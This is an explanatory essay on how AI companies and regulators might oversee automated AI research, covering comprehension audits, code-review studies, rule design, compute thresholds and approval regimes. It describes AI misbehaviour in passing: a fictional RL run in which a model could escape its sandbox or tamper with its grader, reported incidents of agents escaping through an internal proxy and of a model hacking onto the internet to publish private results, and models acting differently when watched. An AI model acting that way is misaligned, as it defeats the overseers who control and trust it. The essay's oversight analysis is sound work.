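On the evening of January 27, 1986, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, 34 people in three locations were preparing for a conference call about the weather. NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, and the forecast for the night was 22°F (−5.5°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the sections of each booster. They advised against launching below 53°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says that their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on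 board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision back to the second shuttle flight, when the O-rings first eroded. The design did not permit any erosion. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, she describes how engineers examined the damage, calculated a safety margin and accepted the erosion, which set a precedent for the next case. Some flights came back with less damage or none, so the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Later the erosion became so frequent that it looked like normal behaviour, and NASA lowered its official risk rating. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

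Vaughan also used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide danger from the people who decide. Work groups specialise, each holds part of the information, and less of it passes between them or up the hierarchy. Psych Safety lists the division of labour among the causes, so the danger can stay hidden even if nobody is trying to conceal it. The fictional team has the same problem on a small scale, with three facts split among three people. NASA may have had some ordinary secrecy as well. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's note on Vaughan's book, mentions a tendency towards secrecy within the separate groups.

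However, NASA's managers had all the information before the Challenger launch and had heard the warning, according to Chicago Reference's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which summarises the same book. Challenger is therefore a poor example of decision-makers who simply lacked the facts. NASA had officially accepted erosion for years, which probably made the warning easier to discount. Its procedures also gave staff confidence, because those who had followed all the rules believed they had done everything possible for safety. An AI company's committee could make the same mistake even with a complete and accurate application.

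### When the people closest to the work are wrong

Challenger also counts against relying on local knowledge alone, since engineers as well as managers had accepted the erosion. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a clearer case. Foam from the external fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had expected from the design stage that flights would damage some of the shuttle's heat-protection tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight, in 1981, staff treated it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan found a series of memos expressing concern before Challenger, but none about foam before Columbia. The people closest to the foam problem had stopped seeing it as a danger, so a head office that accurately collected their views would have been reassured.

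The economist Paul Seabright made a similar complaint about Scott when he reviewed the book in 1999. He thought people enjoy stories in which textbook knowledge fails, and that Scott was telling such stories without noticing the bias. His counterexample was a vineyard in the Languedoc, in southern France. A couple with no winemaking experience bought it in the early 1970s and followed the advice of two professors, a wine expert and a geologist. Their wine became famous and expensive.

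Seabright's vineyard is also a single, well-chosen story, and the professors studied that site before they recommended anything. It supports relying on experts who inspect the ground more than on experts who read forms. Scott had also already denied that he admired local practice uncritically, and he wrote that practical knowledge often goes together with domination and exclusion. His claim was that formal schemes can't work without some practical knowledge.

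A central reviewer can also know things that no team knows. Jensen and Meckling call this "assembled knowledge" and explain it with Hayek's example of half-empty ships. Someone who wants to fill one ship needs to know where it is and what it can carry. Someone considering a business that fills such ships needs to know how many there are and what routes they take, and can ignore most details of any one ship.

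In the fictional company, the committee might notice that 11 teams install packages from the same library. Each team regards the library as a minor convenience, but the committee can see that one fault in it would expose 11 jobs. The shift of RL work away from Astra in August 2026 was a real pattern of this kind, easiest to see in OpenAI's company-wide totals. But if none of the 11 teams mentions the library, the committee can't see that their sandboxes are connected.

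### Could AI carry local knowledge to the centre?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case because it makes local knowledge much easier to transfer. AI can make old records searchable, learn an expert's unspoken habits from transcripts of her work, and find patterns that no person could list. It also lets a head office process far more of the information it receives.

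Their economic model compares central with local ownership of a firm's assets. Suppose there are *N* similar managers, each running one operation, and the head office can process information about *K* of them. Once local knowledge can move, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get without the head office. Suppose there are ten managers and α is one half. If the head office can handle only two operations, λ has to be about eight for the condition to hold. If AI lets it handle all ten, λ only has to be just over 1.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below these thresholds.

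Some firms used technology to centralise decisions decades ago. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Technology can also help local managers decide for themselves. Jensen and Meckling, who also cite Mrs. Fields, describe how the department store J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its local managers, who then decided what to stock. An AI company could similarly use AI to send warnings from the centre to every team and leave the decisions to the teams.

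The model measures economic output, so it can't show that a central reviewer would make AI research safer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that favour local decisions, some of which fit AI research well. Machines that learn from past data do worse on rare cases, and in medicine those are the cases where safety-critical errors matter most. Local decisions may also work better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

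In the fictional case, software could probably have found two of the three facts, the library's internet connection and the forgotten permission, because both are settings that a program can read. A central system could check these settings across every team at once. An AI monitor might also have flagged the short attempts if someone had told it what to look for or it had learned to recognise similar cases. Otherwise, a researcher would have to read enough of the attempts to feel uneasy, and researchers may read fewer of them as agents take over the work.

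## Do researchers still understand the work when AI agents do it?

In the fictional application, three people on the team each knew something the committee did not. Suppose instead that agents had read the pilot's attempts, chosen the package library and changed the permission on the grader's files. The facts might be in the logs, but anyone on the team might not know them. Delegated approval would then give the decision to people who know little more than the committee does.

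Bodkin and colleagues say that no frontier company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce. The available evidence comes from remarks by staff, a study of public software projects, and an experiment on programmers outside the companies.

### What staff have said

Daniel Selsam helped develop OpenAI's methods for training models to reason step by step. In his 2026 *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, in a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, he wrote that human researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research". He said he barely looked at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, known by the pseudonym roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first had produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations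 earlier.

In July 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption. He placed Anthropic on step 3, moving towards step 4. At step 3, automatic checks review the work and people deal only with exceptions. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Neither step includes a check that anyone understands the result.

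Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal, so the remarks can't show how common the experience is. A researcher who stops reading code can still know what an experiment tests and why its result looks odd. But the remarks show that a central reviewer can't assume the person named on an application has read the code behind it.

### Fewer human comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public software projects from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. The projects are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, which others can review and comment on before the project accepts them. The study compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The table leaves out accounts that submitted unusually large numbers of changes, and its last two rows are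 calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| Accepted pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average length when reviewed | About 370 lines | About 600 lines | About 770 lines |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | About 1.5 | About 1.1 | About 1.1 |

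People reviewed nearly as large a share of the changes as before, but they left less than half as many comments per line. Much of that drop came from longer pull requests, since comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter. Some of the extra lines may also have needed no comment, because the line counts include automatically generated files.

Among 337 regular contributors, the median person submitted about 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Reviewers apparently kept working, but the code grew faster than the attention they gave it. Comments per line fell similarly in the 332 projects that were active throughout, so the newer projects in the sample don't explain the fall.

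The results are less clear for the 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. But in the projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44 per cent in June 2026, so newer projects account for much of the drop. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI.

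Comments are an imperfect sign of understanding. A reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it, and people have less to point out when an AI reviewer has already caught the small mistakes. The study found traces of AI use in only 17 per cent of pull requests by the spring of 2026, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. Frontier companies say they use AI for most of their new code, so their reviewers may have even more to read. But their staff also discuss work in meetings and internal documents, which a study of GitHub doesn't cover. The study is good evidence that review can fall behind the volume of code, but it doesn't measure how far this has happened inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

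### An experiment on learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured understanding directly. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Everyone could search the web, and half, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant that would write the whole solution on request. The assistant was based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. All the participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

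In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI scored 50 per cent on average and those without it scored 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about once in a hundred such experiments. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that anyone supervising a coding agent needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been chance. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned from their mistakes. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

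How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who let it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. These groups are too small to prove much, especially as the programmers chose their own approach. Still, the comparison suggests that people can let AI write their code and still understand it if they use some of the time saved to ask questions about it.

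The experiment tested how well people learned something new in about an hour, whereas senior researchers at a frontier company already know their field and direct agents on much longer tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less understanding than a chat assistant does, because people take less part in the work, but they didn't test this. Their result applies best to a new employee, or to a researcher who takes over an unfamiliar system that agents wrote. It is much weaker evidence on whether experts lose knowledge they already have.

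### How much understanding is enough?

No one person understood every line of a large software project before AI either. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, therefore propose a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. For a particular job, it is the least understanding with which a person can still do three things:

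- find errors in an output that looks plausible;
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure;
- recognise when to stop and call in someone else.

Being good at one task does not make up for being unable to do another. A programmer above the threshold may have forgotten the language's syntax but knows what the code assumes and how it can fail.

Lin and colleagues think oversight fails suddenly below this level. While tests pass and results look normal, the AI makes up for whatever the person doesn't know. When something unusual happens, she can't work out which assumption was wrong. This is plausible, but the paper presents no data of its own and gives no method for calculating the threshold. Its suggestions for testing people are more immediately useful. For example, an examiner could plant a bug in a program and ask the person responsible to diagnose it without AI.

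Supervising an agent may not be enough to keep someone above the threshold. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, checking its choices and trying to foresee their consequences. They argue that putting a human in the loop helps only if she can independently see what is happening in it. Someone who relies on a second agent to explain what the first one did doesn't meet that condition.

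### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which a team has to explain its work before it may continue. The auditors would preferably be outsiders embedded in the company, but an internal team could also conduct the audits.

The auditors first choose a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and it may include hundreds of agent runs. Auditors can pick a contribution at random, or because it is important, new or seems to have had too little human review. They prepare without telling the team. Unless they picked the contribution at random, they can drop the audit and record why if they find good evidence that the team understands the work or think the risk is low.

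The company then proposes who will attend. The auditors compare the names with the records of the work and can require others to attend too. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for it, even if agents did nearly all of it. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, though no single person has to know everything. If an expert has left, those who build on her work have a limited time to learn it, perhaps two months for an important system.

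The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must show what they understood when they made the contribution and say if they learned something afterwards. The proposal sets three levels of required understanding.

| Level | What it covers | What the team must show |
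|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process followed | Thorough knowledge, including the reasons for important choices |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good knowledge of the results and any anomalies, and proper care in handling them |
| Limited understanding | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole can explain |

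The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass gives the responsible manager a deadline to close a less serious gap. A single critical gap results in failure. The team must then stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors verify the fix. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the company suspends the unit's permission to release anything, withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards.

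Contributors can ask for corrections to a draft of the report. They or their managers can then appeal to an audit review board, which might be a regulator, a body that accredits auditors or an internal oversight team. The board can hear both sides or order a new audit by different people. Bodkin and colleagues prefer that the board rely on the original meeting, because a second one gives the team more time to study. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

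In an invented example, a team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 per cent of the code. At the meeting, the team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes unfinished runs from the ranking. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in missing scores with the median of the finished runs, so an unfinished run could have been selected as the best. The team fails the audit because nobody knows whether this has happened, even though people had reviewed every pull request and all the automatic tests had passed.

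In a second invented case, an engineer leaves a strange test result out of a report for reasons that don't hold up. His team passes the audit with recommendations, because he can describe what he did and admits that he can't justify it. The audit tests whether researchers understand their work, so a central reviewer would need separate evidence that the research was sound and the model safe.

### Objections to the audits

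Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or some 1,000 working hours. Company staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time needed to give the auditors training and access. This is little work for a frontier company, but the estimate leaves out the time researchers would have to spend understanding their agents' work whether or not an audit came. In a permanent scheme, that would probably be the largest burden, and researchers would lose some of the speed they had gained from using agents. A failed audit could also hold up every team that uses the audited component.

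Sampling keeps the number of audits manageable. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is

chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the failure rate is 25 per cent, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but at a rate of 5 per cent it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. A quarterly sample of 17 could therefore reveal that a company was broadly losing its understanding of its research, but it could easily miss a single team that had misunderstood something dangerous.

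Teams might also rehearse. The proposal counters this with short notice, unscripted follow-up questions and a ban on punishing individuals, which gives them less reason to cheat. Shen and Tamkin's early trials suggest that a rule against using AI needs enforcing. In the first, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, about 25 per cent still did despite explicit warnings. Cheating is harder in a live conversation, but a team whose failure would stop other people's releases still has a strong motive to look well prepared. Cramming does teach the team more about the work under audit, but the auditors would then overestimate how well it understands everything else.

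Auditors will often know less than the people they examine. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have expert qualifications, about two weeks of training in the pilot, and access to code and internal documents. They may use AI to prepare but must be able to conduct the meeting and defend the grade from their own understanding. An auditor needs to know enough to ask a question but not always its answer, because she can ask the team to point to it in the code, as in the example of the unfinished runs. Few people have this expertise, and many of the organisations that employ them depend on the companies for access. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and see mandatory audits, with auditors the company can't choose, as a strong remedy.

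It would be unreasonable to fail a team for not knowing why a neural network behaves as it does when nobody knows, so the proposal exempts such questions. The team must still know about the anomalies and what it did in response. But people could understand every line of their training code and still not know what goals the model has acquired. In his statement, Selsam argues that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so tests reveal less about what they would do unobserved. A team could then explain its safety results perfectly and still be wrong about the model. Bodkin and colleagues accept that their audits provide an early warning and a brake but do not make automated research safe.

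A more basic objection is that AI might review this much work better than people can. Some researchers already aim to automate AI research without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that companies should keep humans responsible until someone makes a strong safety case for removing them. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that human understanding can keep up with the volume of work. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also describe practices that are already moving away from that default.

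Nobody had tried comprehension audits at a frontier company when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to admitting embedded evaluators, but those commitments did not include testing what staff understand. In the proposed pilot, a failed audit would not stop any work. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately and aim to agree at least 90 per cent of the time, although both could miss the same gap in understanding. If they found few problems, the company still wouldn't know whether its researchers understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. Planting bugs, as Lin and colleagues suggest, could help distinguish these two cases, because the auditors would know in advance what a team that understood its code should find.

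## Can a central body write good rules for work it cannot watch?

Even if comprehension audits worked well, most research would never undergo one, so a central body would have to govern that research with general rules, written in advance for jobs the body has never seen. How much it needs to know about those jobs depends partly on whether a rule covers what teams do, what results they get, or how they plan.

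### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classified rules by whether they apply to an organisation's planning, its actions or its results. A rule about actions might tell a factory to fit a particular filter to its chimney. A rule about results might limit smoke and let the factory choose how to meet the limit. A management-based rule applies to planning, and makes the factory study its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Food-safety law often uses management-based rules. A meat plant, for example, has to find the points where contamination could get in and set its own controls there.

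Prescribing an action works best when the regulator knows what prevents the harm and the regulated organisations are similar enough for one method to suit most of them. Requiring a result allows for differences between organisations, but the regulator has to be able to measure the result at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer thought the case for management-based rules was strongest where organisations differ and results are hard to measure. Much AI research fits that description. The table gives one rule of each kind for the fictional team's RL run, in which the model uses tools.

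| Kind of rule | Possible wording | What the central body has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed action | Run all code written by the model in a sandbox with no internet connection, and keep the grader's files read-only. | The settings, throughout the run |
| Set result | The model must not send anything out of the sandbox or tamper with its own score. | Whether either has happened |
| Management-based | List the ways the model could escape or cheat, choose a protection against each, name the person who will stop the run, and update the plan when the job changes. | Whether the plan is good and the team follows it |

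The prescribed action fails if the committee checks the settings only once. When the engineer opened the grader's files to fix a fault, he would have broken the rule without the committee noticing. The team could also honestly claim to comply if it overlooked the package library's indirect route to the internet.

The set result covers both problems, because it doesn't matter how the model gets out. But if nobody reports an escape, the committee can't tell whether the protections worked, the model never tried, or the monitors missed it. Even perfect monitoring would leave doubt about rare events. If *n* independent runs pass without an escape, the true rate could still be as high as

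highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / *n*

at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the committee could rule out only rates above about one in a hundred. To rule out anything above one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean runs, and the model would have changed long before then.

The main attraction of the management-based rule is that it uses the team's local knowledge. It fails when the team writes a convincing plan and then does something else, or overlooks the same danger as the committee. The reviewer also has to judge whether the plan is good enough. METR (2025) published sample wording for company safety frameworks under which development goes ahead only when the company considers the risk acceptable. In a later version, METR warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore copy the sample, follow it faithfully and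 still be poorly protected.

AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* also criticizes the rules that companies and senators proposed after the Hugging Face attack for addressing audits, incident reports and outside evaluators but not sandbox design or the way companies run dangerous tests. In that attack, OpenAI's agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal proxy, a server that passes on approved network traffic. The criticism is fair of a law that consists only of paperwork, but a law that specified a sandbox design would soon be out of date, and it might have specified the same proxy. OpenAI's own security team could prescribe stronger sandboxes after July because it could inspect them and revise the requirements within weeks. A government office is probably better off requiring companies to have sandbox standards, test them and report failures.

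### Rules on what outsiders can see

Another option is to regulate something that outsiders can observe without understanding the research. Computing power is the obvious candidate. The amount that a training run uses is

computing operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a company uses 40,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The total is about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the level at which California's law on frontier models applies. A cloud provider could roughly estimate this total from its own records without reading any code. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that such estimates could reveal large unreported training runs.

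Approvers can't tell from the estimate what the run is for. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lifland and others (2026) proposed a cap on computing power for capabilities research, along with a required delay before companies may use a new model for AI research. Someone would have to decide which research counts as capabilities research, and perhaps only the researchers know enough to do so. The fictional team's RL run, for example, would make the model both a better product and a better assistant for safety researchers. A cap on all research would make this decision unnecessary but could block a large experiment on removing bad behaviour. It would also let through small, dangerous jobs, such as a cyber test with the safeguards off.

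A ban on live internet access during training is more closely connected to the harm. Outsiders can't see compliance as easily as they can see a data centre, but a central security team can test for it without understanding the experiment. The ban wouldn't stop a model from rewriting its grader or sabotaging research inside the company, and it would block ordinary training in which a model learns to search the web or use current software documentation. A company could give the model a stored copy of the web instead, but the copy would miss new pages and the model couldn't practise on real services. An exception for approved websites would bring back the kind of proxy through which the July agents escaped.

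Delaying a new model's use in research would give testers time to find problems before the model helps build its successor. It wouldn't reduce the danger during training or protect the weights from theft in the meantime. A company could also get more research out of an old model by giving it better tools or running more copies. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, June 2026) cited a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days so far that year, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a 90-day delay would often leave researchers using a model from two releases ago. Safety teams would have to wait too unless they had an exemption, and then someone would have to check that the exempt work was safety work.

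In *If it's not safe for the public*, published in November 2026, Brinton proposed that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their internal research, so that the public can see what is driving AI progress. Using a chart from METR's study of Anthropic, he estimated that the company's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September. He thinks the rule would cost companies little revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China, though he concedes it wouldn't slow AI development enough on its own.

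Outsiders could check part of Brinton's rule by trying the public model themselves. But a public model may have filters and narrow permissions that the internal copy lacks, so the rule would also have to specify which version researchers may use. It would need an exception for testing before release, and the July attack happened during a test. The rule would also give a company that wants a better research assistant a reason to release the model early. If a company held a model back because it was dangerous, the rule would rightly stop the company from quietly using it for research. But without another exception, the rule would also stop safety researchers from studying the model.

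These rules give up some accuracy so that an outsider can enforce them. That may be worthwhile for a few severe risks, especially if a company can apply for an exemption. They are less suited to deciding which of thousands of ordinary experiments may go ahead.

### Can anyone define a red line for automated research?

A red line is a limit that triggers a strong response from companies or governments when someone crosses it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether such limits would work for AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

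The researchers were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems, including how to specify the limit. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the danger people worried about. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure, and an easily measured substitute such as a benchmark score may mean little.

The interviewers also asked about a proposed rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. People at Anthropic still approve Claude's work, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the company complies. Yet its research may be close to what the rule is meant to prevent. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that such approval is meaningless unless the person giving it understands the work.

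Others doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. A researcher at a frontier company called checking compliance "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another concern was that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to help when it was needed. One former frontier researcher partly defended crude limits, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company can argue with a committee's judgement for weeks, but it has less room to dispute whether it ran a job above a fixed size.

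Many of the sceptics preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how much research AI performs and more information about internal models. Field and colleagues write in their summary that almost all participants favoured such measures, but in the detailed results they count only five who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds, often volunteering this without being asked. Both findings can be true, because someone can want transparency and thresholds, but the study is weak evidence that researchers would choose reporting instead of limits.

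The sample is also small and not random. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, ten of them through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude helped sort the answers. All the interviews took place before the incidents and pauses of 2026, which may have changed some minds. The study is more useful as a list of problems than as an estimate of how many researchers support red lines.

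Under a proposal called live governance, AI would adapt a general rule to each local context, which is meant to avoid the problem of specification. The central body might write that a model must not be able to influence its own score. For the fictional team, an AI system would turn this into a check on who can edit the grader's files. For a team that uses human raters to score answers, the check might instead be whether the model can contact them. When a job changed, the system could revise the check the same day.

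This would let one rule cover very different projects, but the central body would then have to trust an interpretation it hadn't seen. A team might also keep rewording its description until the system produced a lenient version of the rule. The company could reduce this risk by recording every adapted rule, having people examine a sample, and forbidding the system to relax a few fixed limits. The system would also need to read the job's current permissions directly.

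### How far drug approval fits AI

Proposals for government approval often use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before it may proceed, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to let it. The regulator can insist on particular tests because it can refuse permission, and the tests give it evidence for the decision. The table compares the conditions that help this system work for medicines with those in frontier AI.

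| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A particular molecule or device | A model that developers and users can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Measurable risks | Often known harms, such as liver damage, with long records | Some harms that nobody has seen or even imagined |
| Visible testing | The regulator knows about human trials and follows their results | Companies may not record or share all their internal tests |
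| Visible development | Selling an unapproved drug through normal channels is hard | A company may develop a model without announcing it, though heavy computing use can reveal it |
| A manageable number of firms | Few firms and laboratories work on any one disease | Few firms now lead, but falling costs could let in many more |

AI fits the last condition fairly well at present. In an earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) worried that many scattered developers might produce powerful models that hardly anyone could observe. In 2026, the more immediate difficulty was that a few well-known companies did most of their work out of public view. A regulator would know which companies to inspect but might not know what to ask them for.

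Drug regulators depend on much more than the approval decision. A company must notify the FDA before it begins human trials in the United States, and outside doctors, hospitals and statisticians take part in the tests. Frontier AI has fewer people in such roles. Carpenter and Ezell also compare AI with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022.

An unapproved AI model can also cause harm at an earlier stage than an unapproved drug. A failed drug mostly sits on a shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model, and an agent can cause damage during a test. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs, for some later changes to a model, or for operating the data centres where they train and store models. This would address the danger earlier, but it would be harder to define what is being approved.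 A molecule stays the same throughout a trial, whereas the fictional team might change its grader or data every week.

Testing can also mislead. Companies and regulators tend to test for the dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a trained model may also behave better in a test than in real use.

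Even the FDA's system has gaps after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the new drugs approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments. Companies seem to have less reason to hurry once they have approval. An AI regulator that approved a project on the promise of later safety tests might have the same problem.

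Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval can work for AI. Better tests and closer oversight could make approval better suited to AI, and governments could learn by trying parts of the system first. The comparison supports requiring approval for a limited number of large, identifiable steps much more strongly than for every experiment.

### The dispute over government approval

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro opposes requiring government permission to release models. The paper appeared in May 2026, after a White House adviser suggested that companies might have to prove their advanced models safe. Castro argues that models are information products, closer to publishing than to medicine, and that the United States normally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it in advance.

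His more practical objection is delay. Companies develop models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. He also expects officials to use their power for political ends, and companies to put more effort into pleasing them. Developers in other countries would carry on, and anyone could download the models they released openly. He would rather give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which could work with companies without the power to refuse approval.

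The speech argument is weaker for research than for release, because starting an RL run that gives a model access to tools isn't much like publishing a book. The delay argument may be stronger, because a project can change many times before release. Even a 30-day review would last more than half the 49-day gap between releases. AI Central points out that the leading companies can more easily afford the lawyers and compliance staff that complex rules require, so smaller companies could suffer most.

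The best argument for approval is that accidents can harm people who never agreed to take part. *Internal AI deployments have people worried* (Transformer, July 2026) describes two OpenAI incidents involving models that the public could not use. One was the Hugging Face attack. In the other, a model that was supposed to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. If an accident could kill many people, blocking the work beforehand would protect them better than a lawsuit afterwards.

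Requiring approval can also produce safety evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies test more than they would choose to because the regulator usually wants more proof than they do. The companies also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since much of their future profit depends on approval for their newest products. An AI company that releases a new model every few months would have a similar reason. Under Castro's alternative, a company could stop cooperating when testers found a problem that would cost it money.

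Reviewers could also work closer to the research than an office that reads applications. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US policy, would have government agencies define hazard levels and the protections required at each. Independent examiners would then check those protections from inside the companies. The proposal compares this with the Defense Department's practice of stationing staff in its weapons contractors' factories. Examiners would still miss things, but they could question the engineers directly.

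Castro is right that approval can become political, but officials can also stop a model for political reasons without an approval system. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers because it saw no other way to comply in time. Krikorian complained in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government had published no threshold or technical finding and offered no independent review. As technology chief at Mozilla, which was using Mythos to find bugs in its software, he had an interest in keeping the model available. His criticism is still a good argument for agreeing on the procedure before the next emergency.

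Competition remains a problem because, if only American companies need approval, some dangerous work may happen elsewhere. IFP, a US policy institute, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and ways to verify compliance. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to prepare for internationally coordinated limits on the pace of automated research. Neither proposal yet binds foreign competitors. That weakens the case for broad controls on American research more than the case for measures that mainly protect people from a company's own accidents.

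### What the law covers before release

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models inside companies as well as public releases. Some laws already do, mostly through management-based rules.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies still decide whether to start a training run, but they must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the companies must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an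 authority about one that puts lives in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

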